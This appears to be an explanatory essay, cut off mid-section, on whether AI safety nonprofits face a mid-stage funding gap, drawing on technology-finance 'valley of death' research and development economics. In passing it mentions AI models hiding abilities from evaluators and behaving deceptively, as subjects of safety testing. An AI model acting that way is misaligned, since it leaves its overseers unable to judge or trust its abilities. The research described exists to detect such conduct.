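# The mid-stage funding gap for AI safety organizations

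## How AI safety organizations are funded as they grow

AI safety organizations study and try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence through technical research, policy work, or training people for both. Many are nonprofits that have little to sell and depend on grants from foundations and wealthy donors. The supposed mid-stage funding gap is that new projects can get a small first grant and established institutes can raise millions, but organizations between the two struggle to raise money even when their work is just as good.

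The field as a whole is no longer poor. Donors gave it around $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 a single foundation, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. (Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.)

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, dominates the field, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Other kinds of funder differ mainly in whose money they handle and who decides how to spend it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles most of them. Donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy design giving strategies for very rich people and recommend grants to them. Small-grant funds collect donations and take applications from individuals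 and new groups. One example is the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in August 2026. Regranting platforms, the best known of which is Manifund, give chosen individuals a budget to award as they see fit. Company-linked foundations draw on the wealth of AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has a large stake in OpenAI. Governments pay mainly for research programmes such as AI Forge, through which the US agencies DARPA and NSF support university-led projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It organizes grant rounds in which part-time evaluators advise on how to spend money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz.

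Whatever the funder, a grant usually needs a grantmaker, who finds, investigates and recommends it. 80,000 Hours describes grantmakers looking for founders at conferences, thinking up organizations that should exist, and checking candidates' claims with former colleagues. Grantmakers also write requests for proposals (RFPs), public calls for applications on stated subjects. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due in January 2026, invited expressions of interest from individuals and organizations anywhere in the world.

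### From one founder to a staff of fifty

Marram is an invented example of a new AI safety organization. Its founder leaves a university with an idea for testing whether AI models hide abilities from the people evaluating them, and works on it with one colleague for nine months. Nearly all of the cost is their living expenses. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) argued for its own budget, it estimated that $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years of work. At that rate, Marram needs about $150,000 for its 1.5 person-years, plus some computing time.

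A seed grant lets a project start and usually funds it for up to a year. Marram might assemble one from several regrantors. Manifund (2025) gave each of its regrantors at least $100,000 to spend, typically on seed grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The founder might instead apply to the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, which runs it, argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. Timaeus, a real group that studies how neural networks develop during training, started similarly in August 2023, as a planned six-month project with $143,000 from regrantors, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026).

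The term "seed" can mislead because funders use it for different amounts. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for founders, also has a "seed" stage, which *Frequently Asked Questions* puts at $2 million to $20 million. That amount would fund Marram's two researchers for more than a decade.

Two years later Marram has eight staff and results that AI companies use. It is now a mid-stage organization, meaning one past its first seed grant, with a small staff and a yearly budget of very roughly $250,000 to $3 million. This is an unofficial working range, and an organization with eight staff could fall almost anywhere in the middle of it. Apart Research, a real team of eight, asked for $954,800 to cover a year, including $691,200 for pay, according to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* It also budgeted $47,600 of the total for a fiscal sponsor, a registered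 charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charitable status of its own. Other organizations spend far more per person. Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, spent $5 million in 2025 with 21 full-time staff, according to Epoch AI (2026). At that rate eight people would cost $1.9 million, though Epoch's spending presumably also covers a lot of outside work. In the UK, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget* lists income of about £1.97 million and gross salaries of about £721,000.

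Suppose Marram spends $80,000 a month and has $480,000 in the bank. Its runway, the time it can keep operating on that money, is six months. That may be enough for one serious attempt at raising money, perhaps two, because funding decisions can take months. Coefficient promises an answer within three months on its open call for training programmes and similar work, which is one of the clearer commitments from a funder. Staff who fear for their jobs will also start looking elsewhere before the money runs out.

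Marram also has to approach different funders as it grows. EA Funds expects the Transformative AI Fund to make few grants above $300,000 and none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future, because it thinks institutional funders already serve established organizations well. Marram would need three of these rare grants every year. Several of the larger funders are hard to apply to. Manifund found that, as of November 2026, Longview had no open RFP, the Astralis Foundation took no unsolicited requests, Macroscopic answered few of the proposals it received, and the OpenAI Foundation offered no way to apply for AI safety money. These funders mostly look for grantees themselves, so Marram's director has to spend time becoming visible to them, which leaves less time for the research that would make Marram worth funding.

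Coefficient is the obvious remaining prospect, and on paper it has money for a team like this. The bottom of its "seed" range is $2 million over 18 to 36 months, or roughly $0.7 million to $1.3 million a year. Timaeus made it across the gap. SFF gave it $455,000 in late 2023, and Coefficient gave it two grants, of $2 million and $1.5 million, in 2025. Some organizations do get through, then, but people dispute how often a good one manages it and what it has to give up to do so.

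What a grant may pay for matters almost as much as its size. An organization may spend general support on anything within its mission, but a restricted grant only on a named project. If a funder gives Marram $300,000 to build one set of tests, Marram can pay the engineers who build it but needs other money for the accountant, the rent and the director's months of fundraising. The Foresight Institute, for example, capped overhead at 10% in its 2026 call for AI projects. Rethink Priorities, a research organization with a 2026 core budget of $7.5 million, tells donors that unrestricted money is the most valuable because it lets the organization run more efficiently and act quickly. Larger groups mix the two. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient in October 2026, as well as separate sums that year for computing ($600,000) and a tracker of data centers ($2.74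 million). Epoch can take project money without much strain because general support covers its salaries and rent, but a team of eight whose only grants are restricted cannot.

With fifty people, Marram is an institute. Its budget would be near $6 million a year at Apart's cost per person and near $12 million at Epoch's, excluding any large computing costs. Few donors can fund that alone, but those who can have lately been eager to. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced $68 million over three years for Epoch and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, the new alignment organization into which Timaeus merged. An institute can also combine several kinds of funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that planned to grow from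 15 researchers to more than 30, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, a university center and a fund linked to AI companies among the backers. An institute can also earn money by selling its work, as Epoch has done with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU's AI Office.

Not every organization starts with a small grant. The earliest large grant on Epoch's list is $1.96 million, in June 2022. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, launched in May 2023 with eight people and had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF before any regrantor contributed, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). It has since grown to around forty people. Founders whom the big funders already trust can start in the middle of the funding range or near the top. If a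 gap exists, it presumably most affects founders who start with a seed grant and lack such connections.

### What the claim says

The mid-stage gap hypothesis is that, among AI safety organizations of equal quality doing the same kind of work, those with yearly budgets between roughly $250,000 and $3 million are less likely than smaller or larger ones to raise what they need before they run out of money. Quality here means something like the good an extra dollar would do, which no one can measure directly. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants.

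People often confuse this claim with two others. One is that there is too little money overall, in which case *P* is low at every size. That was a common complaint in late 2024, when Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that funding had not kept pace with the field's growth. The complaint is weaker now. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its growth, and 80,000 Hours quotes one of its managing directors, Luke Muehlhauser, as saying that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves tens of millions of dollars unspent for another year. Both have an interest in attracting grantmakers, but Coefficient is at least not claiming to be short of money. Even so, it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones.

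The other is that one kind of work gets too little money, whatever the size of the organization doing it. Todd, who had just served as a recommender in an SFF round, listed subjects that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had stopped funding, including Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds can suffer, and outreach to high schools. He guessed that organizations in the affected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that they had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that round. These are one insider's rough figures from two years ago, but a shortage of this kind would leave an eight-person think tank and a fifty-person one alike short of money, and a director facing it could easily mistake it for a problem of size.

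Many of those who do think the shortage depends on size place it below the mid-stage range. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was likely to miss new organizations needing less than $250,000. The LTFF complained that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announced a public database of funding opportunities, places the gap among projects too small for the established funders and offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to fill it. Claims by small-grant funders should be discounted somewhat, because they want donors to fund the niche they describe. There is stronger evidence from the first $1 million that grantmaking.ai gave away, in 2026. By Manifund's count, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications and 33 projects received money, so at least 58 projects that a reviewer thought worth funding went without, at a size well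 below the mid-stage range. If new projects have this much trouble getting funded too, the shortage may not be specific to mid-stage organizations.

### Why a few failures settle little

Some organizations run out of money while trying to grow. Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals to draw them into safety research, closed in 2025 for lack of funding. It had applied to all the major funders in its area and said it got "little to no feedback". Arkose reports that 78% of the people it spoke to said the first call had sped up their involvement. The funders may have thought the calls were less effective than that, preferred other ways of recruiting, or liked Arkose but lacked the time to investigate it. They might have turned down the same plan at a tenth of the budget. Without their reasons, it is unclear whether Arkose closed because of any of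 the shortages above or because funders judged that the money would do more good elsewhere.

A healthy funding system would also produce failures at the middle stage. Seed funders make many small grants and expect most of the projects to achieve little, as EA Funds tells its donors. Suppose they fund twenty projects, five turn out to deserve growth funding, and all five get it. There is no gap, even though the other fifteen founders can truthfully say their funding ran out just as they tried to expand. If only two of the five got it, while equally good new projects and established institutes nearly always found funding, there would be a gap. An outsider would see fifteen closures in the first case and eighteen in the second, and would struggle to tell from those numbers whether a gap existed.

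Success stories are biased in the opposite direction. An institute of fifty people has already passed several rounds of scrutiny, so it may raise money more easily because of its quality rather than its size. Manifund used Timaeus and Apollo as examples in posts meant to raise money for more regranting, and chose them because they had done well.

A systematic gap would have to appear across many organizations and several funders, even among groups that do the same kind of work and that knowledgeable people rate about equally. The best evidence would be funders' records of all applications, including refusals, with each applicant's size and the grantmaker's honest opinion of it. Very little of that is public. Manifund's database of AI safety funding, Trace, held more than 4,900 grants in November 2026, but a list of grants leaves out organizations that applied and received nothing.

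## The valley of death in technology finance

People who finance new technology call their version of the mid-stage gap the "valley of death", the period after research money runs out and before commercial money begins. Suppose a scientist shows that a new battery material works in the laboratory. The research grant ends there, because the agency pays for discoveries. Investors might back a battery company, but first they want to know what the battery will cost to make, how long it will last and who will buy it. Finding out can take years, and neither the agency nor the investors think it is their job to pay for it.

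Economists have better evidence about this gap than anyone has about the one in AI safety. The US Energy Department kept rankings of all applicants for certain grants, including those it rejected, so economists can compare firms that won with similar firms that lost.

### A valley or a sea

*Between Invention and Innovation* (2002), a report by Branscomb and Auerswald for the US standards institute NIST, gives the best-known account of the problem. It divides the path to market into five stages: basic research, proof of concept, early-stage technology development, product development, and production. It places the gap at the third, which starts when an invention works in the laboratory and ends when someone can show investors a product with a predictable cost and an identified market.

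Few academic scientists have a reason to do this work, and the agencies that fund them have little reason to pay for it. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies to sell later at a profit, mostly prefer companies that have already finished it. Entrepreneurs in many settings reported that sums between $200,000 and $2 million were the hardest to raise. AI safety organizations report trouble in a very similar range, but the similarity is partly coincidence, because the entrepreneurs were describing single investments in the dollars of twenty-odd years ago, while the mid-stage range is a yearly budget.

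Venture funds had plenty of money, with about $75 billion in unspent commitments from investors in February 2002. Jeffrey Sohl, who studies private investors, told one of the workshops behind the report that investors had capital but couldn't find enough good projects, so the funding gap was really an information gap. Branscomb and Auerswald largely agreed. Few people can judge both whether the battery works and whether it will sell, so the engineer and the investor each have to trust the other on one of those questions. Coefficient Giving similarly complains that it has too few grantmakers for its money.

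Nobody collected data on how much Americans spent on this third stage, so Branscomb and Auerswald made a strict estimate and a generous one for 1998.

| Source of money | Strict estimate ($ billion) | Generous estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Established companies | 1.7 | 16.8 |
| Angel investors (rich individuals backing young firms) | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| Federal government | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| Venture capital firms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
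| Universities | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| State governments | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 5.4 | 37.5 |

The totals are 2% and 14% of the $266 billion that the country put into research, development and new ventures that year. Both rest on bold guesses. The strict figure for companies assumes that 15% of the work in central corporate laboratories counts, a share that Branscomb guessed partly from his experience at IBM. The generous one assigns half of corporate basic research to the third stage, a choice the authors themselves call arbitrary. The ordering is more believable than the amounts. Venture capital is small on either estimate, which surprised people who equated it with innovation.

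Even an exact funding total couldn't show that a gap exists, because it would leave out how much the third stage needed. Branscomb and Auerswald said they were not testing for a gap. They thought a proper test would require data on both supply and demand, and an estimate of each project's value to society. AI safety funders face the same obstacle in showing that a mid-stage gap exists.

Branscomb and Auerswald also disliked the "valley of death" metaphor, which suggests a desert where nothing lives. Vern Ehlers, a congressman with a doctorate in physics, had popularized a drawing of the valley between two peaks. They proposed a "Darwinian Sea" instead, full of big and little fish, where ideas compete and many die.

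The choice between the desert and the sea as an image affects whether more funding looks like the solution. In the desert, good projects fail for lack of money, so more of it would save them. A project in the sea may fail because others were better, and more money might mainly keep weak projects going. However, Branscomb and Auerswald didn't think that competition always picked the right winners. Investors with poor information will let some good projects fail, so there can be a real shortage of money in the sea too.

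### How early money depends on later money

Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak (2007), writing for the Phoenix Center, a policy institute, raised a different objection in *A Valley of Death in the Innovation Sequence*. The usual explanations for the valley, that research is risky and that inventors capture only part of the benefit, also apply to basic research, probably more so. They would explain low funding at every early stage, but not why funding is lower at an intermediate stage than at the stages before and after it. Ford and colleagues built a model to find out what could produce that pattern.

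The model has three stages: basic research, a test of whether the idea is technically and commercially feasible, and commercial production. It uses four quantities:

- V is what the finished product would be worth to its owner. The owner receives it only after the third stage.
- I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the investments that the three stages require.
- r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the costs of borrowing, so a dollar borrowed at stage 1 costs 1 + r₁ to repay.
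- P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the chances that each stage succeeds once the project has reached it. A failure at any stage ends the project.

An investor has to reason backwards from the end. At stage 3 the project is worth funding if the chance of success times the prize exceeds the cost, or P₃V > I₃(1 + r₃). Dividing both sides by P₃ gives the hurdle that V must clear:

V > I₃(1 + r₃)/P₃

At stage 2 the investor still has the stage 3 bill to come. The stage 2 money also pays off only if both remaining stages succeed, so its cost is divided by both probabilities:

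V > I₃(1 + r₃)/P₃ + I₂(1 + r₂)/(P₂P₃)

At stage 1 all three bills lie ahead:

V > I₃(1 + r₃)/P₃ + I₂(1 + r₂)/(P₂P₃) + I₁(1 + r₁)/(P₁P₂P₃)

In an invented example with no interest, the three stages cost $1 million, $2 million and $10 million, and their chances of success are 20%, 50% and 80%. The hurdle at stage 3 is $10 million divided by 0.8, or $12.5 million. Stage 2 adds $2 million divided by 0.4, or $5 million, which raises the hurdle to $17.5 million. Stage 1 adds $1 million divided by 0.08, or $12.5 million, which raises it to $30 million.

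If three inventions are worth $40 million, $25 million and $15 million to their owners, private investors will start only the first. They will keep funding it as long as it succeeds, because the value needed to justify continuing falls at each stage as past costs stop counting. If profit-seeking investors make every decision, no successful project loses its funding halfway.

Making the middle stage riskier doesn't change this. Suppose investors demand double repayment at stage 2, so that r₂ is 1. The hurdle rises to $22.5 million at stage 2 and to $35 million at stage 1. Investors would previously have started an invention worth $32 million, but now they don't. Total research falls, but promising projects still don't accumulate at stage 2.

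A valley appears when the first funder has a different aim from later investors. Suppose each of the three inventions would be worth $50 million to society, and a government agency therefore pays for stage 1 of all three. If all three succeed, private investors compare the value of each with the stage 2 hurdle of $17.5 million. They fund the inventions worth $40 million and $25 million to them and refuse the one worth $15 million. Nobody pays for the next stage of the refused invention, even though it has passed its first test and would be worth far more to society than it would cost to finish.

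The agency hasn't done anything foolish here. Without it, the $25 million invention would never have started either. Ford and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 1,000 projects with randomly drawn costs, values and chances of success:

| Who decides | Funded at stage 1 | Funded at stage 2 | Funded at stage 3 | Finished innovations | Socially worthwhile projects funded on reaching stage 2 |
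|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who counts all social benefits | 834 | 164 | 72 | 53 | 100% |
| Profit-seeking investors | 342 | 81 | 38 | 27 | 100% |
| The same investors, with extra risk at stage 2 | 327 | 78 | 36 | 25 | 100% |
| Public money at stage 1, then profit-seeking investors | 834 | 118 | 52 | 38 | 72% |

Only the last row has a valley, and it also has 11 more finished innovations than the row with profit-seekers alone. A shortage at the second stage can therefore appear because funders have become more generous at the first. Founders who couldn't get second-stage funding would be right that worthwhile work was going unfunded, even though the system as a whole was doing better than before. It might do better still if the agency moved some of its money from stage 1 to stage 2, but Ford and colleagues left the best split open.

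Ford and colleagues added a second mechanism, based on what investors know. Projects lie on a line from 0 (pure science) to 1 (selling products), and each investor picks a point on it to build expertise. The further a project is from that point, the more the investor charges for the risk of misjudging it. The point that keeps these charges lowest is the average position of the three stages, weighted by how much money each is likely to need. With the invented numbers above and stage 2 exactly halfway along, that point is 0.5, where the feasibility work is. If the government takes over stage 1, investors no longer need to understand basic science, and the best point shifts to about 0.86. Stage 2 is then further from their expertise, so funding it costs more. Ford and colleagues admit that the effect could also run the other way, since a large increase in publicly funded research would give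 investors more stage 2 projects to specialize in.

The conclusion that only a funder with non-commercial aims can cause a valley is too strong outside the model, because the model's investor knows every cost and probability from the start. Real investors may begin a project in a boom and find two years later that nobody will fund the next stage, even if no subsidy was involved. It is safer to conclude that the value of early funding depends on whether later funding will come, and that trouble follows when the first funder doesn't take this into account.

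### Looking for the valley in the data

In the doctoral thesis *A Policy Framed Analysis of the Valley of Death*, Ferguson (2014) checked whether the famous drawing of the valley matches what Americans actually spent. Politicians believed it did. Of 84 mentions of the valley in the Congressional Record that concerned innovation, 61 described a shortage of funding, and 48 of those placed the shortage in the middle of development.

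Between 1998 and 2011, federally funded university research and company research together came to about $29 billion a year for basic research, $43 billion for applied research and $161 billion for development, with no dip in the middle. The familiar picture of two peaks and a dip comes from plotting each sector's spending as percentages. Universities devoted about 76% of their federally funded research spending to basic research, 20% to applied research and 4% to development, while companies devoted 4%, 18% and 77%. These percentages don't reflect that companies spent nearly eight times as much as universities.

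Ferguson then counted only the university research that led to a reported invention, roughly $6 billion a year. On that basis, companies outspent universities at every stage, including the first. Ferguson concluded that the difference between the two sectors was not specific to the middle stages, and that inventions failed because of weak market demand, as in the Darwinian Sea.

The first half of that conclusion is sound, and it shows that the drawing is wrong. The second half goes further than the data allow, because the totals don't show which projects applied for money and failed to get it. Most corporate research improves products that companies already sell, so $38 billion of applied research in industry may include very little for an outside inventor's battery. Later stages also tend to cost more, so spending could rise at every step and still fall short of what good projects need in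 the middle.

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) follows individual firms to see whether money is the obstacle. It uses the Energy Department's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which makes federal grants to small technology companies in two steps. The first grant was about $150,000 for nine months of work to show that an idea was sound. Winners could then apply for a second grant of $1 million, paid over two years.

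Firms applied in small competitions on narrow subjects, with about ten applicants and fewer than two winners in each. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing the number of awards, which a separate office decided. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should therefore be much alike, apart from the money. Comparing them helps separate the effect of a grant from the tendency of good firms to win grants and do well anyway.

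The first grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19% and its chance of ever earning revenue from 52% to 63%. Winners produced nearly three times as many patents as losers within three years. The youngest firms gained most. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, also reports that the grant roughly doubled the chance of getting venture capital.

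A $150,000 government award probably helps firms attract investors who deal in millions because the firms spend it on testing their technology and can then show that it works. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company trying to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a first grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive credited the testing. Howell thinks the award is unlikely to work as a seal of approval, because the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed and sensible investors would have no reason to trust them.

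This is good evidence of an early shortage, in which some firms that investors would eventually want could not reach them without a modest sum first. A shortage at the next size up is much less clear. The second grant, more than six times larger, had no consistent effect on later venture capital. The estimates are imprecise and don't rule out a gain of as much as 12 percentage points, but even then the first grant would have done several times more per dollar. Howell reported no measurable effect of the second grant, apart from a small one on patents, in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a 2022 research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research.

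Part of the reason is which firms applied. Nearly 40% of first-grant winners never applied for the second. Of those, 19% received venture capital within two years of the first grant, compared with 8% or 9% of those that did apply. Some of the most attractive firms had found private money and no longer wanted to do the paperwork. The rules also kept them out, because a firm couldn't change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors. This left a weaker pool of applicants for the second grant. Still, about four in five non-applicants had no recorded venture deal in those two years, so success can't explain why most of them didn't apply.

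Howell recommended moving money from second grants to first ones. In 2012 the Energy Department spent $112 million on 111 second grants, which Howell estimates could have paid for 750 more first grants. Ford and colleagues instead suggest considering more support for the middle stages. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Howell and Ford's team measure success differently. Howell mainly asks whether a grant draws in private investors. The project stranded in Ford's model is one that private investors don't want, because most of its benefit goes to other people. A second grant that kept such a project alive would look like a failure if judged by later venture capital.

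Cohen, Feldman and Stern write in *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the hardest point often comes even later, after the second grant, when a firm must find a customer, an investor or a buyer. They took part in official reviews of the programme at several agencies, but this is their judgment rather than a measurement. It suggests that adding another stage of funding can delay the gap without closing it, which should concern any funder planning a special grant for mid-stage organizations.

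### What changes when there is nothing to sell

None of these economists studied AI safety nonprofits, so it is debatable whether their results apply to Marram, the hypothetical organization that tests AI models for hidden abilities. Marram sells nothing and has no shares to offer, and no later investor will profit if it succeeds.

For Marram, V has to be the good it would do, in the opinion of whoever is deciding, rather than a sum of money that everyone is trying to estimate. In Ford's model, the valley appears when one kind of funder hands over to another with different aims. A nonprofit doesn't face the handover from public benefit to private profit, because its later funders are also trying to do good, but they may disagree about what is good. If the regrantors who gave Marram its seed grant care most about hidden abilities and the large foundations care most about something else, Marram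 can do exactly what its first funders hoped and still find nobody to pay for the next step. If a single donor with settled views paid at every stage, this cause of a valley would disappear.

Seed funders could protect themselves by checking whether later funding is likely before they make a grant. Ford and colleagues quote an investor whose group asks venture capitalists whether they might later fund a company, and declines to invest if the answer is no. Suppose a $150,000 seed grant to Marram would fund a pilot with a one in five chance of working. If the pilot works and a larger funder takes over, the good done is worth $3 million more than the later grants cost. If it works and nobody takes over, Marram publishes its results, which are worth $300,000. With an 80% chance of later funding, the seed grant has an expected value of about $490,000. With a 10% chance, the expected value is about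 $114,000, which is less than the grant, so the seed funder would do better to keep the money.

The $300,000 case differs from the battery company's. In the model, a project that stops halfway is worth nothing, but a research group that closes after two years may leave behind papers, software and trained people, so a seed grant with no follow-on grant isn't always wasted. How much is left varies a great deal. Other researchers can still use a published method for testing models after the group that wrote it has closed, while a training programme that closes before its second class leaves less.

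Marram is worse off than a startup when a funder hesitates. A startup can offer a nervous investor a larger share of the company, and investors who lose money on nine firms can make it back on the tenth. Marram can't offer shares. It can ask for less money or promise to do more of what the funder wants, but such a promise may pull it away from its best work. Grants carry no interest, so nobody earns extra for taking on a risky organization of awkward size.

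The early backers also have weaker incentives to help with the next round. An investor who owns part of a startup gains when someone else buys in at a higher price, which gives the investor a financial reason to make introductions and help raise money. Regrantors own no part of Marram. They may help because they believe in the work or want to build a reputation for spotting good projects, but many have day jobs and other grants to make.

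Howell's results apply only partly to safety groups. A first grant probably helps a safety group as it helped energy firms, by paying for a demonstration that outsiders can inspect, but the group can demonstrate less. Oscilla could show investors that its generator worked in water. Marram can show that its tests catch models hiding abilities, but whether this makes a disaster less likely remains a matter of opinion, and a large funder may want to investigate that for itself. The disappointing results of second grants are a poor guide, because some of the strongest firms in the Energy Department's programme left for private money before the second round. Most strong safety groups have no other source of money, apart from the few that become companies, so they would still be applying, and a second grant might well help them more than it helped the energy firms.

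A successful company also eventually stops needing investors, because its customers start to cover its costs. At that point it has crossed the valley, which a research nonprofit never quite does. Even with fifty people, Marram would depend on donations, and losing its largest donor could put it back in the position it was in with eight, but with a far bigger payroll. Businesses that sell useful goods to poor customers fall somewhere between Marram and the battery company, and their backers call the funding shortage they face the "pioneer gap".

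## The pioneer gap and the missing middle among social businesses and charities

Businesses that serve poor customers face the pioneer gap before they have shown that they can pay for themselves. *From Blueprint to Scale* (Koh, Karamchandani and Katz, 2012) named the gap. The consultancy Monitor Group produced the report with Acumen Fund, which invests donated money in such businesses.

*From Blueprint to Scale* divides a company's growth into four stages. At the blueprint stage, the founders write a business plan and build something that works. They then validate the plan by selling to customers to find out whether people will pay enough to cover the costs, and they change the product or the price if people won't. Next they prepare the market, which can mean hiring managers, training suppliers and explaining an unfamiliar product to customers. The company can scale only after that, by moving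 into new places and lowering its costs.

Most investors want to come in at the last stage. Of 84 funds that Monitor found investing in Africa or across several regions, six offered early-stage capital.

Husk Power Systems, which makes electricity from rice husks in the Indian state of Bihar, got stuck at the second stage. Dichter, Katz, Koh and Karamchandani tell its story in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The founders had put nearly $170,000 of savings and prize money into two plants serving about 800 customers, but investors still thought the company too risky. In 2008 the Shell Foundation asked what investors would need to see, and offered grants on condition that Husk achieved it, starting with three more plants in six months. By the end of that year Husk had about ten plants and could attract a $1.65 million investment led by Acumen. The foundation's grants totaled $2.3 million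 between 2008 and 2011, more than the investors put in during that round.

### Why investors wait

Koh and colleagues call the investors' caution rational. Companies selling to the poor rarely produce the one huge success that makes up for a venture fund's failures. The best of 50 African businesses that Monitor analysed had net operating margins of 10% to 15%, and Acumen's eight most profitable companies averaged 6% after tax. Funds typically want returns within five to seven years, but new businesses of this kind in India took more than a decade to reach a reasonable size.

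At the prepare stage, a company that teaches villagers why they might want insurance also creates customers for its competitors. Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which worked out how to lend very small sums to poor people, took 17 years to break even. Equitas, an Indian lender that started three decades later with the model already established, took one year. A donor should be pleased, because the imitators reach more people, but the first company's investors have paid for work that later companies use for free.

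Acumen's own history supports this explanation. It put 78% of its money into the first two stages in its first few years, but only 39% in the three years before the report. Meanwhile, it stopped making grants, and in 2009 it started using some money it had to repay with a return. But some of the shift came from second and third investments in companies it had already backed, so the change in funding can't explain all of it.

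The evidence that good companies go without money is weaker. Monitor studied the needs of more than 700 businesses in Africa and India, but didn't count how many viable companies looked for money and failed to get it. Koh and colleagues left the constraints on funders for others to examine. Of 439 promising African businesses, Monitor judged only 32% to be commercially viable and capable of growing large, and only 13% were operating at scale. Investors who complained of a shortage of good companies may have been right. Koh and colleagues think the shortage exists because too few funders support companies for long enough to become good. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with their data.

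Of the 71 companies in Acumen's portfolio, 67 had received grants before they reached the last stage. That doesn't prove much either, because Acumen had considered and turned down thousands of others. If most of those had received grants too, the grants would explain little about which companies succeeded.

The term soon came to cover a later stage. Saldinger (2014), in *More seed capital key to bridge the 'pioneer gap' for social business*, wrote that social entrepreneurs regularly got money to test their ideas but lacked money to grow. This is closer to what AI safety groups complain of. Meanwhile, in an interview with Scott Anderson for NextBillion, Koh discussed a sequel about barriers outside the company, which can defeat even well-funded entrepreneurs.

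### Testing for a missing middle

People who work on business in poor countries call a similar complaint the "missing middle", and they use the term for two different claims.

Lenders and investors use "the missing middle" to mean a range of loan and investment sizes. Omidyar Network's *Enterprise Segmentation Summary Report* (2020) applies it to firms seeking $20,000 to $2 million, which are too big for microfinance and too small or risky for banks. The report also cites an estimate that small and medium firms in poorer countries are $930 billion short of the finance they need. Another article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review puts the difficult range at $50,000 to $1 million and attributes the difficulty to the cost of arranging small deals.

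Development economists use "missing middle" to describe the firms themselves. The idea is that poor countries have many tiny workshops and some large factories but few firms in between, supposedly because small firms can't borrow enough to grow, or stay small to escape taxes and regulations. In *The Missing "Missing Middle"*, Hsieh and Olken (2014) checked this distribution of firm sizes using records of manufacturers in India, Indonesia and Mexico that included small informal firms, which most surveys leave out. If the middle were missing, a graph of firm sizes should have two humps, one for small firms and one for large. They found a single hump at the smallest sizes, with firms becoming steadily rarer as size increased.

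| Country and year | Share of | 1–9 workers | 10–49 workers | 50 or more workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2011 | Firms | 97.9% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| | Workers | 64.8% | 12.1% | 23.1% |
| Indonesia, 2006 | Firms | 96.8% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| | Workers | 54.0% | 12.0% | 34.0% |
| Mexico, 2008 | Firms | 91.7% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| | Workers | 22.5% | 10.6% | 67.0% |

The share of firms falls from left to right in every country, but the share of workers dips in the middle. Hsieh and Olken traced the belief in a missing middle to older tables that grouped workers in this way.

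The grouping creates the dip. In a hypothetical country, firms with one to nine workers employ 500 people. Firms with 10 to 19 workers employ 40, and firms in the next three size bands of ten employ 30, 20 and 10. Firms in each of the fifty bands after that employ 6. Employment never rises from one band to the next, yet the three groups in the table would total 500, 100 and 300. The last group looks big because it has no upper limit. When Hsieh and Olken plotted the real shares of workers in bands of ten, the dip disappeared.

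They also found that larger firms produced more value added per dollar of capital. If small firms were short of money, an extra dollar should achieve more in a small firm than in a large one. This evidence is only suggestive, because it measures the average return on the capital a firm already has, which may differ from the return on the next dollar.

Regulations had little visible effect on firm size either. In India, firms with more than 100 workers need permission to lay people off, which should lead many to stop just short of that size. But there were 1,370 firms with 97 to 100 workers and 1,013 with 101 to 104, a difference of only 357 in a country with 17 million manufacturers. Hsieh and Olken concluded that it was probably large firms that were held back, by costs that rise gradually with size. They added that help reserved for small firms could make things worse by rewarding them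 for staying small.

James Tybout, whose survey contained the most cited of the old tables, disagreed. In *The Missing Middle, Revisited*, Tybout (2014) argued that two humps were the wrong thing to look for, because the middle can be thinner than it should be without a second hump. His benchmark was the Pareto distribution, which economists often fit to firm sizes. Under this distribution, the share of firms with more than x workers is x^(−k), and those firms employ x^(1−k) of the workforce. A larger k means that more of the firms are small.

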